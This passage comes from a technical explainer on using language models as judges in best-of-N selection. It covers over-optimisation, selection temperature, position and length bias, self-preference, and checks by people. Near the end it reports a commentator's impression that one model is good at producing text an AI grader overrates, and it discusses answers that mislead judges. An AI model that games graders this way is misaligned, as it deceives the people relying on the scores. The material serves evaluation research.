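Sriraman and Block also question measuring success by average quality. They use the win rate instead, the probability that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one from the same model, because people usually compare answers rather than give them meaningful scores. They measure the judge's error by how often it puts two ordinary answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with the right N is about as good as any method can be. The conclusion changes because an extraordinarily good answer can raise the average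 a great deal but counts as only one win.

Too large an N still causes over-optimisation, even by these measures. Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top N/M answers, where M is fixed in advance. If the shop generated 256 summaries and set M = 16, it would pick from the top 16. About 2.6 of these would invent a refund, so the risk of choosing one would be 16%, compared with 92% for best-of-256. But best-of-16 has nearly the same risk, at 15%, and needs far fewer summaries. The remedy is therefore mainly useful to someone who has already generated too many candidates.

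### A model with a finite best number

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a simpler problem that they can largely solve with formulas. A model guesses a number several times, and a judge scores each guess by its distance from the number the judge believes is right:

score = −(guess − judge's target)².

Suppose the right answer is 100, the model's guesses follow a normal distribution with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, and the judge scores guesses higher the closer they are to 110. A single guess has an average squared error of 200. Choosing the highest-scoring of six guesses lowers this to about 42, because the judge's upward bias offsets the model's downward bias. With 16 guesses, the error rises to about 61. With more guesses, the chosen one gets closer to 110 and the error approaches 100. If the judge's target were 120, the error would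 approach 400, twice that of a single guess.

Halder and Pehlevan also allow selection to be partly random. The chance of choosing a guess is proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the selection temperature. At T = 0 the guess with the highest score is always chosen, and at a very high T the choice is almost random. T is separate from the temperature setting that controls how varied a language model's answers are.

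Their formulas for high temperatures show how the judge's error affects the best settings. Let s² be the variance of the guesses, a the right answer minus the model's average guess, and b the judge's target minus the same average. Define

A = 2ab + s² and B = A + b².

If A is positive, a little selection helps. If T is also below 6s²B/A, there is a finite best number of candidates, and going far beyond it increases the error. The approximation requires T to be much larger than s², so this condition matters mainly when b² is large compared with A, meaning that the judge's target is far from the model's usual guesses. For k candidates, the best temperature is about

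T = 4s² (1 − 2/k) B/A.

The temperature therefore has to be low enough to use the judge's information, but high enough that selection doesn't exaggerate the judge's mistakes.

In their conference slides, Halder and Pehlevan extend the argument to other kinds of answers and scores. Weak selection helps when answers with higher scores tend to have smaller errors. Stronger selection can backfire if the worst answers tend to get unusually high or low scores. A judge can give higher scores to better answers on average even though its very highest scores are misleading.

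A judge with the wrong target can therefore sometimes do better than one with the right target. When selection is partly random, a judge that slightly exaggerates can offset a bias in the guesses. This doesn't contradict the proof about perfect ranking in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which applies when the highest-scoring candidate is always selected.

Halder and Pehlevan also tested their predictions with real language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct judged the answers without seeing any accepted or rejected examples. As predicted, there was a best number of answers and a best selection temperature. Giving the judge more detailed instructions lowered the best temperature but barely changed the best number of answers. They describe the agreement as qualitative, and the judge was small and old by 2026 standards. Still, this is more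 direct evidence about judges than the experiments with trained reward models.

When a strong trained verifier replaced the judge, errors fell almost steadily but only modestly as the number of answers grew. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of answers cut the error rate by about 12% for Llama-3-8B and about 4% for a small DeepSeek model. In the idealised problem with a perfect judge, doubling the number of guesses eventually cuts the squared error by 75%.

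### Adjusting the caution to each query

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right amount of caution depends on how the highest scores are distributed, which varies by query. When high scores are rare (a light tail), bold selection is useful because it finds the few answers that stand out. When many answers score close to the maximum (a heavy tail), bold selection is more likely to pick one that the reward model overrates.

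Their method estimates the tail from the top K + 1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

κ = average over the top K scores r of log[(1 − next score below the top K) / (1 − r)].

With K = 2, top scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 give κ = 1.04, while 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 give κ = 0.04. The method then sets

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ marks the midpoint between bold and cautious selection. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is about 1.9 for the first set of scores and 1.3 for the second.

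The value of α determines how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice. An answer's selection weight is

[1 + (α − 1) × score / λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ is a setting that applies to all queries. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(score / λ), and at α = 2 it is 1 + score / λ. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.8 under the first rule, but only 1.1 times as likely under the second.

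Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to 1,024 answers per query, using the same three tests as Huang and colleagues and a set of open-ended queries. Best-of-N often improved at first and then declined. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher quality than InferenceTimePessimism and generally kept it as the number of answers grew. For the open-ended queries, they used another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, so only the tests with known answers provide independent evidence.

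The method is hard to use with a general judge and few candidates. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is unreliable with fewer than 50 answers. They used trained reward models, whereas the main judge in Landesberg's experiment used only about 20 different scores. If several answers tie near the top, their scores provide little information for estimating the tail, and if one of them scores exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. Limiting N is more practical for a pool of four or 20 candidates.

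### When no candidate is good

Careful selection helps only if the pool contains a good candidate. If each answer is good with probability p, independently of the others, a pool of N answers has a 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ chance of containing at least one good answer. With 16 answers, this is 56% for p = 5% but only 1.6% for p = 0.1%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says that the candidates must also be diverse, since near-copies tend to fail together. Twenty rewordings of the shop's prompt A would probably all lead to summaries that omit the same outstanding actions.

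Another option is to improve the candidates before selecting one. The method in *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) retrieves high-scoring examples related to the query, has the answering model rewrite them in the style of the task, and adds them to that model's input. The method then generates N answers and selects one in the usual way, without retraining. On tests of safety and mathematics, it gave better results for the same N and needed fewer answers to reach a given level of performance.

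Fewer answers also mean less risk of over-optimisation. Suppose the examples raise the share of good answers from 2% to 10%. A pool of eight then has a 57% chance of containing a good answer. Without the examples, it would take 42 answers to reach the same chance. If 1% of answers mislead the judge, the chance that the pool contains at least one of them is 8% with eight answers and 34% with 42. This assumes that the examples don't make misleading answers more common. They could if the reward model overrated the examples themselves, because the answering model would imitate their faults.

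Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, similarly use the model's own answers. Their method generates answers one after another and adds only the high-scoring ones to the model's input. They prove that ordinary best-of-N is not optimal when the model behaves like a mixture of better and worse sources of answers. Learning from earlier successes lets the model draw more of its answers from the better sources.

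The equivalent in prompt selection is to show successful prompts to the model that writes new ones, as Kim and colleagues did for image prompts.

### The best prompt depends on the number of answers

So far, the prompt has stayed fixed while the number of answers grew. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best prompt for generating a single answer may not be the best for generating several and choosing one.

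In the paper's example, Prompt 1 succeeds 40% of the time on one query and 90% on another, while Prompt 2 succeeds 62% of the time on both. The table gives the average success rates. The first two rows come from the paper, and the third shows the average for a perfect judge, given the same success rates for each prompt.

| Method | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 65% | 62% |
| Majority vote among ten answers | 63% | 77% |
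| Perfect choice between two answers | 82% | 86% |

Prompt 1 is better for a single answer, but Prompt 2 improves more with repeated attempts. Prompt 1 already succeeds 90% of the time on one query, so more attempts add little there. On the other query, most of Prompt 1's answers are wrong, so a majority vote makes its results worse.

The order of the prompts can reverse again if the judge is poor at identifying the best answers. Suppose the answers from one prompt have an average quality of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while those from another average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If quality is normally distributed, a perfect choice among four answers gives about 0.65 for the first prompt and 0.70 for the second. If the judge's within-query correlation is only 0.27 for both prompts, the results are about 0.61 and 0.59, so the first prompt is better.

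Mahmud and colleagues found such reversals in practice. With Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the prompt that was best of three on a small budget was no longer best when majority voting could use more answers. In a best-of-N test with two prompts and up to 24 answers, the better prompt and the right number of answers depended on the cost of computation and the relative importance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

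Their search method therefore treats each combination of a prompt and an N as a separate option. It tests the options in rounds and drops the worse half each time. To save calls, it reuses answers across values of N, so a set of 16 answers also provides four sets of four. Ten prompts and values of N from 1 to 16 give 160 options, which take eight rounds.

However, their best-of-N calculations use the same score to pick an answer and to measure its quality. This in effect assumes a perfect judge, so the calculations cannot show over-optimisation. With an imperfect judge, a user should choose the prompt and N by checking the selected answers against people's verdicts or known correct answers on a sample of queries.

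### Applying the results to prompts

Mahmud and colleagues test choosing a prompt and the number of answers together. The other studies in this section concern answers to a single query, so applying their findings to a pool of candidate prompts requires several assumptions.

The formulas for best-of-N assume that the candidates are independent draws from a fixed source. This is reasonable if a model writes 20 prompts separately from the same instructions, but not if a search rewrites the prompts the judge currently rates highest, because the new prompts can inherit whatever the judge overrated in the old ones. Over-optimisation could then begin at a smaller N than it would with independent draws. For prompts, coverage depends on how often the prompt-writing model produces a good prompt, not on how often the answering model produces a good answer.

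The random errors that remain after averaging the judge's scores over many queries inflate the winning prompt's score, but they don't necessarily lead to a bad choice. For instance, if 20 prompts are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 0.05, the winner will look about 0.09 better than it is, but the shop loses nothing by adopting it. A consistent error does more harm, for example if the judge overrates a reassuring sentence that one prompt adds to every summary.

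The shop can look for the point where quality starts to decline. Huang et al. and Hsu et al. generated a large pool of answers for each query and drew smaller sets from it, so they didn't have to generate new answers for every N. The shop could generate 64 summaries for each of 50 chats and let the judge choose from sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64. People would read only the winners, at most 200 summaries. If they accept far fewer winners from the sets of 64 than from the sets of 16, the shop should stop at 16, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

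## Biases that turn a judge into a poor reward signal

A judge is biased if its score depends on something unrelated to quality, such as the order of two answers. The usual test is to change only that feature and count how often the verdict changes.

A bias affects selection only if it treats candidates differently, for example by adding ten points to long summaries but not to short ones.

### The order of the answers

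A pairwise judge should reach the same verdict whichever answer comes first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three inexpensive models judged 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

Newer judges often have less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that it has almost disappeared from the five 2026 language models it tested. But some fairly recent models still have it. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini favored the second position in 273 pairs and the first in 27, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored the second in 68 and the first in 38.

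The direction of the position bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in that experiment, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), on 21 of 29 questions, it preferred the first answer most of the time. A correction developed on one task may therefore increase the bias on another.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the order of two answers matters most when they are close in quality. They often are in prompt selection, especially when the prompts are rewrites of the same good prompt. If the shop always put the current prompt's summary first, the judge could keep a slightly worse prompt in use or replace a slightly better one.

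Judging each pair in both orders removes this advantage. Let d be how much better one answer is by the judge's own standard, and b the advantage of coming first. A common model, which *DIAL* (2026) discusses, adds the order effect to the difference in quality:

P(choose the answer when it comes first) = σ(d + b)
P(choose the answer when it comes second) = σ(d − b)

Again, σ converts a score into a probability. The average of the two is above 50% exactly when d is positive, so the better answer still wins on average, but a strong bias makes the verdicts less informative. With d = 0.5 and no bias, the better answer wins 62% of the time. With the same d and b = 2, it wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, an average of 55%. A lead of two standard errors then takes about 155 verdicts instead of 63.

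Swapping also doubles the number of calls. If contradictory verdicts count as ties, Llama 3 8B would decide fewer than a quarter of the pairs. When there are many queries, an alternative is to randomise the order for each call, which requires no extra calls. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this with judges that ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's chance of first place ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position. For a single query, randomising only makes the direction of the bias random, so it is better to use both orders.

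### Length

Recent studies disagree about how much length matters, partly because they measure it differently:

| Study | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Reliability without Validity* (2026) | 21 models | Length bias below 0.011 for every judge on MT-Bench |
| *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* | Five judges | The longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 pairs |
| *Judging the Judges* (2026) | Five models | Three preferred expanded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral |
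| *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* | Five 2026 models | All five showed a bias when the test changed the length of the better answer |

The second result comes from comparing ordinary answers, where the longer one may win because it is more complete. Expanding an existing answer with text that adds nothing useful is a better test of the effect of length itself. The judges in *Judging the Judges* could also tell when extra length was useful, correctly choosing a complete answer over a truncated version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

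Trained reward models can prefer short text. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a Llama-based reward model from AllenAI chose the correct solution to a mathematics problem 81.2% of the time when that solution was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, had the opposite bias, choosing the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A correction that cancels the length signal raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions to 75.5% without lowering its accuracy on concise ones, but it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions to 46.6%.

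A simple calculation shows how much a preference for length matters. Suppose a judge's score is quality + λ × length, with both measured in standard deviations and independent of each other. Then

P(the longer answer wins) = 1/2 + arctan(λ) / π, and recovery = 1 / √(1 + λ²).

A mild preference for longer answers does little harm when the candidates all come from a single prompt. If the longer answer wins 53.7% of the time, λ is about 0.12 and recovery is still 99%. If it wins 75% of the time, λ is 1 and recovery falls to 71%.

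Length bias can do more harm when the judge is choosing between prompts, because one prompt may produce longer answers to every query. Suppose two prompts are equally good, but one produces answers that are two standard deviations longer. With λ = 0.12, the judge would choose the prompt with longer answers 65% of the time after five queries, 88% after 50 and 99% after 200. More queries reduce the random error but not the bias, so the bias increasingly determines the result.

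The shop can check for this by comparing the average length of each prompt's summaries with its score. A length limit in every candidate prompt would remove much of the difference. Telling the judge to ignore length is easy, but such instructions vary in effect. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of judge and bias-reduction strategy. Five gave statistically significant improvements, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests, with gains of 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash.

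### Text from the judge or its relatives

A judge that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by subtracting a reference score from the judge's score for its own answer and counting only the excess as self-preference.

A judge can also appear to prefer its own answers because the questions are hard. A model that gets a hard question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from an equally capable model. If those figures were 40% and 35%, self-preference would account for only five percentage points of the 40%.

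Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so quality can't explain the preference.

When one model writes all the answers, self-preference applies to every candidate and should rarely change the winner. The risk is greater when the candidates come from different sources. If the shop asked a judge to compare prompt B, which a person wrote, with the judge's own rewrite of it, the judge might unfairly favor the rewrite. The same applies to answers from different models.

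The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another model family, but this does not guarantee different preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, as well as models from their own family. The Prompt Duel Optimizer's prompts did keep their lead when judges from other families scored them, although the lead was half as large with the newest judge.

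Judges also share mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a grading experiment in which language models repeated about 96% of the errors that Jev, a specialised decision model, made most confidently. In the paper's own bias tests, the query accounted for about 40% of the variation in whether a verdict changed, so some queries tended to mislead many judges.

Shared errors limit the benefit of a panel. If a share r of the error variance is common to all judges, averaging K judges leaves

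r + (1 − r) / K

of a single judge's error variance. With r = 0.4, five judges leave 52%, and no number of judges can bring it below 40%. The same formula applies to repeated calls to one judge, but r is then higher because all the calls share that judge's biases. Averaging eight ratings helped GPT-5.4 considerably on RewardBench 2, which suggests that much of its error there was random.

### Confident wrong answers

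A judge can prefer a wrong answer because it sounds reliable. Researchers can test this by making an answer's tone more confident or adding a reference to an expert, while keeping its content the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that signs of authority and an emotional tone affected the 2026 judges' verdicts. Bandwagon cues, which claim that most people hold a certain view, biased none of them.

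Changes in tone misled nearly every judge on some queries and almost none on others. The query accounted for 90% of the variation in changed verdicts, so a panel of judges would have helped little. The rewrites meant to change the tone may also have changed other things about the answers, and according to the paper, only human judgments of the same answers could settle whether they did.

Some text raises a judge's score without being better, and the danger of selecting it grows with the number of candidates, as with the shop's invented refunds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but a search that rewards high scores would encourage the same behaviour.

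The best protection is to give the judge something to check the answer against. A judge that sees only the summary can't tell whether the refund was £18 or £81, but it can if it also has the original chat and an instruction to check every amount. Known correct answers are even better where they exist.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

An LLM judge's scores can change with the wording of its instructions, even when the meaning stays the same. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment with logically equivalent mathematical comparisons in which the words "more", "less" and "equal" steered models towards the corresponding answer. A judge may therefore rank two summaries differently depending on whether it is asked which is better or which is worse.

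Scoring each answer alone avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of items in the instructions can still affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's choice depends on the order in which the possible scores and the criteria are listed. It proposes varying the order and averaging the results, which takes several calls per answer.

Listing 5 before 1 on the rating scale may raise every score equally, without affecting selection. Reordering the criteria is riskier because it may give one of them more weight, and prompts differ in which criteria they satisfy. In the shop's example, B led D by 0.06. If the new order lowered B's score by 0.04 and raised D's by 0.04, D would win. The shop can test for this by rescoring the saved summaries with two or three equivalent sets of instructions. If the winner changes, the evidence doesn't support a clear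 choice.

### A test on research proposals

Judges have more trouble when there is no simple test for good work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence.

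Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, with margins of error of about ten points, so their ranking means little. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

The order of the proposals explains some of the difficulty. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over both orders, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate. Repeating a judgment in the same order also changed the result, so not all of the inconsistency came from position:

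| Judge | Average change in probability after swapping the order | Average change after repeating the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 points | 4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 points | 16 points |

Averaging repeated calls could reduce the variation in the last column. Swapping is still necessary for the rest.

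The judges also paid too much attention to how closely a proposal answered the query that had inspired it. Although the criteria included an instruction not to focus on this, 42% of their explanations relied on it when both proposals came from the same query. When the researchers hid the query, the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs rose by an average of 17 points.

When Fable 5 could see the queries, it was right on 69% of pairs from different queries but only 31% of pairs from the same query. That is a concern for best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same query, though the 31% is very uncertain because there were only 18 same-query pairs. Hiding the query is impractical for most tasks, because the judge needs it to tell whether an answer addresses the question.

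A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but most of the other models did not clearly improve.

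Models can do better when they see the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design machine-learning experiments, receive the results and decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on eight tasks. Designing experiments is not the same as judging proposals, and the model was newer than those in the original *TASTE* test, but the contrast is still a reason to run candidate prompts where possible instead of relying on how promising they look.

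### When the judge copies the surface of its examples

Labelled examples can also bias a judge. If all the accepted summaries are paragraphs, the judge may reject a good summary because it is a list. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found a similar fault in personal reward models, which mostly failed to pick up on which answers the user had preferred.

In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues gave general models, acting as judges, the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on other proposals, which are close to accepted and rejected examples with reasons. The table shows how often the models then matched the labels on proposals from queries that weren't in the examples. The averages are calculated across all 19 models.

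| Judge | Neither | Criteria only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Adding examples to the criteria improved 12 models, made six worse and left one unchanged. The average gain of three points is encouraging, but it could partly reflect the choice of pairs, because all the models judged the same small set.

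The models' explanations were less encouraging, because models shown examples often relied on simple rules about which techniques and settings a researcher liked. One judge noted that a researcher gave low scores to ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data. It also marked a proposal down because the researcher had given a similar one a low score. Baig and colleagues saw this as overfitting and chose to use only the criteria, without the examples, for the benchmark.

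Such rules can be accurate, though. The models had to predict a particular researcher's verdict, and that researcher may have disliked synthetic data. The rule becomes harmful if the pattern is accidental, or if the goal is to find good research rather than to predict one person's taste. Changing only the surface features of an answer can show whether a judge has picked up an accidental pattern.

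The shop could take several good summaries and write each one as both a paragraph and a list, with the same facts. The judge would score both versions with and without the labelled examples. The effect of the examples on its preference for paragraphs is then

(paragraph − list, with examples) − (paragraph − list, without examples).

Suppose paragraphs score 0.80 on average and lists score 0.55 when the judge sees the examples, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 when it doesn't. The examples have increased the judge's preference for paragraphs by 0.23, from 0.02 to 0.25. This would count heavily against prompt D, which produces lists.

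The shop could break the accidental link by showing an accepted list and a rejected paragraph, each with a reason that refers to the facts. Examples very similar to the candidate are not always a problem, since they worked best in *AtelierEval*, but their labels need to depend on quality rather than on the features they happen to share.

### Checks by people

People can catch biases that the judges share, but a quick verdict from one person is also unreliable. Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% when they discussed the proposals in pairs, revised their scores and kept only the judgments they were strongly confident in. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not have the same effect.

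The discussions showed that in 17% of the 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can quickly reveal. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% came from weighting importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Discussion may not resolve those, so some comparisons have no clear winner even among experts.

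For the shop, this means having two people read the same summaries separately, then discuss any they disagree on. They should not see the judge's scores or know which prompt produced each summary. They need a random sample to estimate how often the judge is right. To find a particular bias sooner, they can also look at cases where it is most likely to matter, such as a much longer summary that won or a pair whose verdict changed when the order of the summaries changed.

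A small number of human comparisons can also correct the judges' scores. *DIAL* first estimates how order affects several judges, then uses the human comparisons to align their combined verdicts with people's preferences. It tracks the uncertainty from both steps, so a few human verdicts don't make the result look more certain than it is.
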